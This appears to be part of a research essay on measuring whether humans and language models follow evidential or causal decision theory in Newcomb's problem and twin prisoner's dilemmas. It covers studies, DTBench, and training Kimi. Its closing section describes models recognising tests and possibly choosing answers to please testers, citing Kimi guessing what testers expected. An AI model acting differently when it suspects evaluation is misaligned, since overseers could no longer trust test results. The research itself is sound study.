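The causal figures for group statistics assume that the agent is certain its choice has no influence on the contents. A real agent may have a small residual credence in backward causation or cheating, which would spoil the experiment at the standard prizes. Suppose a causal agent has a net causal credence of 0.02. With K at 1,000 dollars, it takes one box against the statistical predictor, because it gives up 1,000 dollars for an expected gain of 20,000. With K at 500,000, it takes both boxes, because its expected payoff is 480,000 dollars higher than from taking one. It would then need a net causal credence above 0.5 to take one box.

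A high K also makes the other conditions more demanding:

| K in dollars | Causal agent takes one box against group statistics if its net causal credence exceeds | Causal agent takes one box against simulation if its credence that it is the copy exceeds | Evidential agent takes one box against group statistics if the accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 200,000 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.6 |
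| 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.9 |

If K is 500,000 dollars, a causal agent that gives the simulation only an even chance of being conscious may not take one box, because its credence that it is the simulation would be between a quarter and a third. If K is 200,000 dollars, the agent could have more doubt about the simulation being conscious and still take one box, while a residual credence of 0.02 that it is the simulation would still be too small to change its choice.

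An agent that takes both boxes against the statistical predictor and one box against the simulation behaves as CDT predicts. If it takes one box against both, it may follow EDT, or it may follow CDT and believe strongly that its choice influences the contents even when the predictor uses only statistics. If it takes both boxes each time, it may follow CDT and be sure it isn't the simulation, or it may follow EDT and doubt that the predictor's accuracy applies to itself. Ticket prices and direct questions can help separate these explanations. With human participants, the simulation version can only be hypothetical, so Neal's doubt about hypothetical answers applies to it too.

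### Whether bets can reveal the rule behind them

Bets are themselves choices, so using them to identify the agent's decision rule is circular if the experimenter must already know the rule to interpret them. That is necessary only when EDT and CDT would value the bet differently. They value the surprise ticket the same way once the agent has acted, whether or not the act was forced. They also agree about most ordinary bets, which is why people can find out one another's beliefs without first settling Newcomb's problem.

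This reply is consistent with the earlier proof that every evidential agent has a causal twin. In the worked example, the twin pays what the agent pays for each ticket, but to do so it must believe that its free decisions influence the box and that acts determined by a coin do not. The experimenter must therefore assume that any influence the agent believes in does not depend on who or what decides the act. An agent's explanation of how the influence works can support this assumption. If the agent believes that picking up the second box sends a signal back in time, it should expect the signal whether or not a coin made it pick up the box. If it believes that its decision sends the signal, the assumption fails, and the experimenter has to rely on the agent's answers about free choices.

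Price holds that causal beliefs are not independent of how an agent decides. If so, the prices after forced acts would still be informative, but they would not measure a separate belief about free choices.

### When the predictor might foresee the bets

A predictor good enough to foresee the choice between the boxes might also foresee what the agent will pay for a ticket. Suppose the agent thinks high bidders are easier to predict than low bidders. Its own bid would then be further evidence about the forecast. An evidential agent would consider this evidence when bidding and a causal agent would not, so the ticket would no longer have the same value under both rules.

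This problem remains even if the experimenter tells the agent that the contents depend only on the forecast of its choice between the boxes, because the bid might still be a sign of what kind of agent it is. She has to assume that once the agent knows which act it performed, its bid gives it little further evidence about the contents. She can check this by asking the agent how likely the million is before she mentions a ticket, then comparing the answer with the price. A difference of two or three hundredths would not matter in the worked example, where the two beliefs are 0.8 apart.

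### Whether stated beliefs guide what the agent does

An agent's stated beliefs might have little to do with its choices. A person may say what sounds sensible, and a language model may produce a probability that doesn't affect its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) developed two tests for this and applied them to language models making medical diagnoses. The researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to choose an action for the same patient, so that stating the belief could not affect the action.

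Their first test checks whether the model's action helps predict the patient's true condition once the stated probability is known. If it does, the model has used information it left out of its answer. The second checks whether the model's actions shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Neither test requires knowing how much the model values each outcome. The researchers found that the models' actions did contain information missing from the stated probabilities, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

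The first test would give a misleading result if an experimenter applied it to the boxes, because when the predictor is good, an agent's choice helps to predict the contents even if the agent has honestly stated how likely it thought the million was before choosing. The experimenter should instead test the agent on ordinary decisions where its act isn't evidence about the outcome. If its stated probabilities guide its actions there, she can use its answers about the boxes, assuming it reports its beliefs equally well in both settings. The tests can't confirm this assumption, because beliefs about influencing a prediction are much less familiar than beliefs about a diagnosis.

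### Whether beliefs stay the same between measurements

The test combines answers from several situations, so it also assumes that the agent's beliefs do not change between them, but they might. An agent that learns that a coin will sometimes decide its act may begin to doubt the predictor or think about influencing the past for the first time. Seeing the contents of the boxes could change its beliefs even more.

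*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models how agents revise their causal beliefs after seeing the results of their actions. In one example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people begin to breed them. When the number of cobras rises, he learns that his understanding was wrong. In another, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never sees anything that contradicts its belief.

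An agent that always takes one box and finds the million is in a similar position to the tribe. If it believes that its choice puts the money there, nothing it sees will count against the belief. But if a coin flip makes it take both boxes and it finds the million anyway, it may abandon the belief the experimenter was trying to measure. She should therefore keep every opaque box closed until she has finished all the measurements.

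She can also vary the order of the situations and repeat the first measurement at the end. If the price of the ticket has moved from 90 cents to 60, the agent's beliefs have changed, and she cannot combine its answers. If the price is the same, she still has to assume that the beliefs did not change in the middle and then change back. If the agent is a computer program, she could start a fresh copy from the same saved state for each measurement, so that one measurement cannot affect the next. But the instructions for a forced act could still give the program different beliefs from the instructions for a free choice.

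## What have experiments on people and language models measured so far?

Researchers have put Newcomb's problem, or something close to it, to students, online workers, philosophers and language models. Most studies recorded only choices. A few also changed or measured how strongly people linked their act with the outcome. None of the main studies measured all three numbers that would identify an agent's rule: its conditional difference, its net causal credence and its switching ratio.

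### A computer version of the problem

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The instructions, which Neal reprints, said that Box A held 20 points and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. They also said that a program developed at MIT had analysed the participant's earlier answers and predicted this choice, though no such program existed. According to the instructions, 92 per cent of those who chose only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who chose both boxes. Twenty-six people chose only Box B and 14 chose both.

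A participant who believed these figures and applied them to herself had a conditional difference of 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75. At these prizes, one box has the higher expected value under EDT if that difference is above 20/250 = 0.08, and at 0.75 its advantage is 167.5 points. An evidential participant would take both boxes only if she gave the figures less than about an 11 per cent chance of applying to her. A causal participant would take one box if her net causal credence was above 0.08. Shafir and Tversky told everyone the same accuracy figures and, as Neal describes the study, did not measure participants' beliefs about the predictor or about causation.

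The instructions also asked participants to tell the experimenter their preference before pressing a key to see the result, so that the program could not change its guess. This made cheating harder, but it may also have given participants the idea that the program could cheat.

Neal also objects that the stakes were only about a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little reason to question the program's record or to think for long. This objection is not decisive, because Ambuehl and colleagues cite several economic experiments in which errors of judgement persisted, sometimes slightly weakened, when researchers raised the stakes by orders of magnitude. But someone who gives up a few cents on a whim might not give up a thousand dollars.

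Shafir and Tversky thought that many one-boxers were following neither rule. In their prisoner's dilemmas, some people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whatever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. They called this nonconsequential reasoning and suggested that it also explains why people take one box. They also discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing that they can.

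However, an evidential agent would behave the same way. If she thinks the other player will probably choose as she does, her own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate too, so she cooperates. Once she knows what the other player did, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she defects. To distinguish evidential agents from people who reason nonconsequentially, a researcher would have to ask participants how likely they think the other player is to cooperate if they cooperate themselves, and if they defect.

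The experiment could have worked without deception. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of those who took one box and 71 per cent of those who took both. Neal warns that these rates are probably too high, since Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people. If the rates are accurate, the conditional difference is 0.41, five times what is needed for EDT to recommend taking one box at these prizes.

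### Acting to get a good diagnosis

People can also act for the sake of good news when there is no predictor. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then put the arm in again. According to Stanford University News Service, they told the students that the study was about how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. They then told one group that tolerating the water for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthier heart, and told the other group that tolerating it for less time was.

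Participants tended to change how long they kept an arm in the cold water in the direction that gave the better diagnosis. Quattrone and Tversky varied what the act was evidence of and assumed, reasonably, that nobody thought it could change the heart. But a long life matters much more than a minute's discomfort, so even a slight suspicion that enduring cold strengthens the heart could lead someone who considers only the effects of an act to hold on. Only the group told that a long time was the good sign faced a Newcomb-like choice, because for the other group taking the arm out early was both better news and more comfortable.

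The website Dinámicas Grupales reports that nine participants afterwards admitted trying to change their times. Only about 20 per cent of these thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 60 per cent of those who denied trying. The groups are small, but the difference is what one would expect from Eells's tickle defence, since someone who knows that she kept her arm in the water to get a good result has learned little about her heart.

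In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer describe this kind of self-deception as treating an intervention as an observation. A person deliberately produces a result, then interprets it as if she had merely noticed it. In their four experiments, participants tracked dots. They predicted that people could deceive themselves in this way only when the situation was vague enough to allow either description, and their title indicates that they concluded this.

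This makes a conditional difference harder to measure. A participant might give one probability that her heart is healthy if she holds on for longer, and another if she holds on for longer in order to look healthy. Her answer would then depend on how the experimenter describes her act, even though both descriptions are true.

### Changing the causal story

In their 2009 experiments, Hagmayer and Sloman tested whether people treat choices as interventions by giving participants different causal explanations for the same correlation. For example, men who do household chores might be healthier because chores are exercise, or because some third factor leads men both to do chores and to look after themselves. Participants were more willing to recommend chores to a friend who wanted to be healthier when the explanation was that chores are exercise.

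CDT predicts this result, which shows that people can accept a correlation without acting on it. But EDT can recommend the same choice. A man who takes up chores because a friend told him about the research is not showing the trait that led other men to do them, so his choice may not be evidence about his health. The experiment would distinguish CDT from EDT only if participants still thought the new choice was a sign of good health, and it did not establish that they did.

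Ambuehl and colleagues report that people draw systematically different inferences from observing something than they do after an intervention. So it makes sense to ask people separately about signs and causes, although they may find the distinction harder to apply to a predictor than to chores.

### An AI system as the predictor

The largest of these studies, and the most informative about belief, is *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which reports four online experiments with 1,305 people. In the basic version, Box A held one dollar and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly. Others read that a random device had determined its contents. Both groups read that the contents were already fixed. The AI system made no real predictions, and Naito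 and Shirado deliberately told participants nothing about its accuracy.

In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took one box when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, and 26 of 100 did so with the random device. The second experiment had 601 participants. Some first messaged a chatbot that asked about their purchases and attitudes to luck, then claimed to know what they would do next. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants estimated how many times in 100 tries the predictor would match the choice they had made. The table's last column is not from the paper and shows what EDT recommends if the average estimated accuracy applies to both acts.

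| Predictor | Took one box | Average believed accuracy | Better act under EDT, and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, no conversation | 45.0% | 62.1% | Two boxes, by 27 cents |
| AI system, after a conversation | 42.0% | 62.9% | Two boxes, by 23 cents |
| Random device, no trial draws | 15.3% | 50.4% | Two boxes, by 98 cents |
| Random device, after trial draws | 15.3% | 49.7% | Two boxes, by $1.02 |

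With these prizes, an evidential agent takes one box only if the conditional difference is above one third, or the accuracy is above about 67 per cent. The average participant thought the AI system was less accurate than that. Some individuals must have thought it was more accurate, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between how accurate one-boxers and two-boxers believed it to be. So differences in the measured beliefs do not explain who took one box.

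Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI predictor shifted people from causal towards evidential reasoning. They suggest that taking one box depends on believing that the system can predict you and on tending to act as you expect yourself to act. A statistical model that treats behaviour as a mixture of the two kinds of reasoning also supported their conclusion. When participants explained their choices in their own words, one-boxers more often related their choice to the AI's prediction, and two-boxers more often called their choice independent of it.

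This interpretation is plausible, but each participant gave only one of the two probabilities that EDT needs. Someone who took one box might have thought the AI system was 62 per cent accurate for people who take one box and 90 per cent accurate for people who take both. Her conditional difference would then be 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52, enough for EDT to recommend one box. Naito and Shirado also did not ask whether people thought their choice could affect Box B. Participants were told in the instructions that it could not, but some may not have believed this, especially with an AI system that might still be watching.

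Participants thought the random device matched their choice about half the time, so both rules favoured taking the extra dollar, yet 15 per cent or more left it. These people may have misunderstood the task, despite passing a comprehension check, or wanted something other than money. Presumably a similar share left the dollar for these reasons with the AI system, so not every one-boxer there was following EDT.

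Nozick guessed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time, and Neal disagreed. Here people thought the predictor was right about 62 per cent of the time, and more than two in five took one box, although the possible prize was only three times the sure one. This favours Neal, at least for small sums. But no one told different groups that the same predictor had different accuracies. Replacing the AI system with a random device changed believed accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but it also changed everything else people associate with AI.

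The third experiment used hypothetical stories. In one, a company has interviewed the participant and has already decided whether to offer her a job, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere. She must now accept or decline an interview with another company. Across three such stories, people made the choice that corresponds to taking one box in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI system had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when nobody had. The effect is therefore not limited to AI predictors. The stories also make it easier to imagine that the choice affects the outcome, since a real company might hear about the other interview and withdraw its offer.

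In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For one group, the AI system always predicted two boxes, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing declined, but 30.6 per cent still did it in the last round. Participants' average estimate of the system's accuracy stayed at about 57.6 per cent across the experiment, which is again too low for EDT to recommend one box if the same accuracy applies to both acts. For the other group, the system always predicted one box, and one-boxing remained stable. Participants in this group who always took one box got three dollars each round and never learned that taking both would have given them four.

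### What philosophers say they would do

The PhilPapers surveys ask professional philosophers which answer to Newcomb's problem they accept or lean towards. In the first survey, in 2009, about 21 per cent favoured one box, 31 per cent favoured two, and 47 per cent gave some other answer. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* gives the 2020 figures as 31 per cent for one box and 39 per cent for two. Among decision theorists, 20 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent favoured two. A 2013 survey of the online rationalist community, whose members often discuss decision theory, found 63 per cent for one box and 7 per cent for two.

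These surveys assume, without checking, that respondents hold the standard beliefs. That matters less for decision theorists, who know what the problem stipulates and are reporting a view about the right answer. Their votes for two boxes are fairly good evidence that they endorse CDT. Votes for one box are harder to interpret, because people can reach that answer through EDT, functional decision theory (FDT), or an argument like Spohn's. People who endorse a rule also may not follow it when real money is at stake.

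### What language models answer

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* tested whether nine language models would take one box or two. All nine chose one box, although one model first declined to answer. The question did not specify the predictor's accuracy, so the models had to assume one. OpenAI's o4-mini assumed the predictor was more than 99 per cent reliable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered on the condition that it fully believed the premises.

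The models also gave different reasons. GPT-4o wrote that an inclination to take both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, which is evidential reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the choice to playing against a perfect copy of itself. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was deterministic, that a good predictor would have a model of its reasoning, and that taking one box would "lock in" the good prediction. DeepSeek-R1's explanation sounds more like choosing a policy, or even like believing that the choice influences the prediction. The author notes that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

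An informal test in early 2026 presented Newcomb's problem to seven models, four American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box. They were then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only 1,001 dollars. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini did not, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

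The next problem was the smoking lesion, in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The agent enjoys smoking and wants to avoid cancer. CDT recommends smoking, since abstaining cannot remove the lesion. EDT may recommend abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 unit to the agent and cancer is worth −100, that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and that 60 per cent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 20 per cent of non-smokers. If the agent simply adopts these frequencies as its probabilities, smoking lowers its expected utility under EDT by 0.4 × 100 = 40 units through the higher probability of cancer and raises it by only 1 through enjoyment, so the agent abstains.

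The tickle defence can reverse this. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, which the agent has already noticed in itself. If 70 per cent of people with the craving have the lesion whether or not they smoke, then smoking gives the agent no further evidence about the lesion. The agent's self-knowledge has "screened off" the lesion, and EDT favours smoking by 1 unit. FDT also recommends smoking if the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision procedure.

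All six models that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi was not very confident. The author concluded that the models seem closest to functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends taking one box and smoking.

### Why the three answers do not identify a rule

At least two other combinations of decision rule and belief give the same three answers as an FDT agent that trusts the predictor. This comparison is a new calculation and was not part of the test.

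| Rule and beliefs | Prize of 1,000,000 dollars | Prize of 1,001 dollars | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT, accuracy 0.9999 | One box, by 998,800 | One box, by 0.80 | Smokes |
| EDT, accuracy 0.9999, craving screens off the lesion | One box, by 998,800 | One box, by 0.80 | Smokes |
| CDT, even credence that it is the predictor's simulation | One box, by 499,500 | One box, by 0.50 | Smokes |

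The causal agent in the last row cares about what the real participant receives. It takes one box at the smaller prize because it considers a gain of 1,001 dollars and a loss of 1,000 dollars equally likely, and the gain is slightly larger. It smokes because no predictor is involved and smoking does no harm.

At the smaller prize, an agent that follows EDT or FDT takes one box only if it believes the predictor's accuracy is above 0.9995. At an accuracy of 0.99, both rules favour two boxes by about 19 dollars. A causal agent with credence 0.4 that it is the simulation favours two boxes by about 200 dollars. The two models that switched could therefore be following EDT, FDT or causal decision theory.

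The author took the refusal to switch as a sign of principle, and Claude similarly wrote that a model that changed its answer at low stakes would not be a principled one-boxer. But an agent that maximises expected utility should respond to the stakes. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated expected payoffs of about 990 dollars for one box and 1,010 for two, but DeepSeek took both boxes and Grok took one. If Grok believed the predictor was 99 per cent accurate and cared only about the money, its answer contradicts both EDT and FDT. It may have been repeating a familiar answer to the problem.

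The test was also very small. Its author used ordinary chat windows and mostly single prompts, and asked each model the smoking question in the same conversation, after it had answered the other questions. Two of the models had access to the author's account, and the stated confidence levels changed when the author asked again. The author presented the test as an exploration, and newer models have since been released.

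### A benchmark for decision theory

DTBench is a more systematic test, with 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. They ask, for example, what a given rule recommends. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, for instance whether a model recommends taking one box. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the benchmark, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

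Oesterheld and his colleagues reported in December 2024 that language models that understood decision theory better, or were more capable in general, were more likely to take one box. Epoch AI's public chart shows only accuracy on the capability questions, but its data export includes the share of attitude answers that match evidential decision theory.

An answer to an attitude question can agree with EDT only, with CDT only, with both or with neither. Each label is based on the beliefs that the question describes, so it can be wrong if a model's answer also depends on other beliefs. For example, a model that follows CDT but treats every predictor as possibly simulating it would be labelled as agreeing with EDT on many questions about predictors. The capability questions help a little, since a model that does well on them can at least work out what each rule recommends.

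In August 2026, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory they thought correct. Both answered functional decision theory (FDT) every time. This is far better evidence of what the models endorse than a single conversation would be, but it does not show how they choose.

### Training a model against its twin

The same researchers tested whether training could change a model's views. They used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player was another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Some versions gave the lone defector 10 points.

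Kimi attempted each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each attempt by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15, then trained the model to make above-average attempts more likely. If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47 points. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 24/15 = 1.6. The training therefore reinforces defection whenever the group is mixed, even though a group in which everyone defects earns nothing.

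After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory was correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32 per cent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

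### Did training change the rule or the belief?

The researchers describe Kimi as more sympathetic to CDT. But it could have come to defect because it thinks its choice is weaker evidence of what its twin does. Let a be Kimi's probability that the twin cooperates if Kimi does, and b the same probability if Kimi defects. In the basic version,

V(cooperate) = a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1

V(defect) = b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b

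An evidential agent cooperates only if a − b is greater than 0.5. If the twin is equally likely to match either choice, the probability of a match must be above 0.75. In the versions that give a lone defector 10 points, that probability must be above about 0.92. If Kimi is an evidential agent, it could start to defect without changing its decision rule if its estimate of the probability fell below the threshold for that version.

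The researchers point out that playing against an exact copy does not guarantee a strong link between the two choices. The two instances run separately and with some randomness, so they share only a probability of cooperating. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, it would learn nothing more about its twin from its own choice, and EDT would recommend defecting. If it thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of its twin cooperating would be 2/3 if Kimi cooperated and 1/3 if it defected. That difference is too small for EDT to recommend cooperating. An evidential agent cooperates if it thinks that instances like it almost all cooperate or almost all defect, and doesn't know which.

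A third possibility is that training changed Kimi's belief about whether its decision settles what every copy does. Before training, Kimi mentioned FDT and related theories more often than EDT. Whether an FDT agent cooperates depends on that belief, as with the identical programs in MacDermott and colleagues' example.

The training method reinforces any change that leads to defection, whether that is a new rule, a weaker belief in the link, a different idea of what a decision affects, or just a habit of writing about dominant strategies, so it can't show which of these changes occurred. The results after training provide some evidence, but they conflict.

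Kimi's answers about which theory is correct suggest that its decision rule changed, or at least the rule it endorses, because those answers do not depend on any belief about a twin. Its written reasoning in one published example, about two market stalls, also suggests a change of rule. At the start of training, Kimi wrote that an identical twin would choose as it did, and cooperated. At the end, it again wrote that its twin reasoned identically, but concluded that both would defect, and defected. It still described the link between the two choices but no longer treated it as a reason to cooperate.

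The evidence from the benchmark is less clear. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, 21 concerned predictors, copies or other agents, where belief in a weaker link could explain the change. The other 3 were abstract, as were the 2 answers that moved towards EDT, so the abstract questions show almost no net shift.

The researchers did not report Kimi's values for a and b. To find out what training changed, an experimenter could ask the original and the trained model for both probabilities, in conversations separate from the choice. If both models gave 0.95 and 0.05, but only the trained one defected, a weaker believed link would not explain the difference. If the trained model gave 0.6 and 0.4, an evidential agent with those beliefs would defect too. The experimenter would also have to ask each model what its decision affects, to check whether training had changed an FDT agent's beliefs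 about its copies.

### What could reveal a model's causal beliefs

Stated probabilities are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times, in fresh conversations, and ask separately about signs and causes. For one DTBench question in the Kimi experiment, the model was told that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing on an internet forum, and was asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT. Kimi answered CDT in 11.8 per cent of nearly 1,000 attempts before training and in 25.4 per cent afterwards. Repetition matters because asking only once before and once after training would most likely have produced the answer EDT both times and shown no change.

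These probabilities may still not guide the model's choices. The tests by Yamin and colleagues can check this for ordinary decisions, but checking it for Newcomb's problem is harder because a model was probably trained on many arguments about the problem and can reproduce any of them.

Written reasoning has the same weakness. It can show that a model has considered influence, simulation or a common cause, and it can reveal assumptions that nobody asked about, such as o4-mini's figure of 99 per cent. But models sometimes write out one line of reasoning and then do something else, as Grok seems to have done with its 990 and 1,010 dollars. On the question about the forum, Kimi repeatedly reversed its position within a single answer. A better test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the choice changes too. If someone inserts the claim that the prediction cannot depend on the model's output,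 and the model still takes one box, a belief that its output affects the prediction is unlikely to explain its choice.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that any agent able to generalise well across a certain range of situations must have learned a causal model of the relevant variables, at least implicitly. This gives some reason to expect capable language models to represent causes internally. Researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads a particular feature from the model's activity, on ordinary cases such as a switch that turns on a light and a barometer that merely signals a storm. They could then apply the probe while the model works on Newcomb's problem.

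The proof does not show where such a causal model would be, or whether it would extend to a predictor the language model has never encountered. A probe might also detect the words people use about causes instead of a belief about them. The probe's result would be more convincing if changing the feature also changed the language model's choice in ordinary decisions where only a causal belief should matter.

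### Suspecting a test and suspecting a simulation

Language models may recognise when they are being tested. The researchers kept words such as "prisoner", "twin" and "decision theory" out of their training prompts, but Kimi still reliably recognised the set-up. In its reasoning about the forum question, Kimi considered whether the question came from a benchmark and tried to work out which answer the testers expected. These remarks don't show how likely Kimi thought a test was or how much that possibility affected its answer.

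A model can suspect that it is being tested without believing that it is the predictor's simulation. In a mere test, there may be no boxes, money or real participant, so neither choice wins anything. Only the belief that it is the simulation gives a causal agent a reason to take one box for the money, because the simulation's answer decides whether a real box gets a million dollars.

Suppose a causal model assigns a 90 per cent probability to being in a test with no money at stake, and 10 per cent to being the real participant, whose choice cannot affect the box. Taking both boxes is better by 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 dollars, so suspecting a test reduces the advantage of taking both boxes but doesn't change the recommendation. If the model instead assigns 9 per cent to being the real participant and 1 per cent to being the predictor's simulation, and it counts the real participant's winnings as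 its goal, taking one box is better by 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 9,910 dollars.

A model that suspects it is being tested can choose differently if it wants to please the testers. In the first case, suppose it thinks they hope it will take one box, and it values meeting their hopes as much as 200 dollars. That adds 0.9 × 200 = 180 dollars to the value of taking one box, which then exceeds the value of taking both by 80 dollars. An observer might attribute the choice to EDT or to a belief about simulation, when the model took one box to please the testers.

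A model's suspicion that it is being tested can overlap with a suspicion that it is in the predictor's simulation, because developers test models partly to predict what they will do once in use. If a model thinks its answer in a test will decide how much people later trust another copy of it, and it cares what happens to that copy, then the test plays the same role as the predictor's simulation. An experimenter therefore needs to ask the model both how likely it thinks it is to be in a test and what effects it expects its answer to have outside the test.
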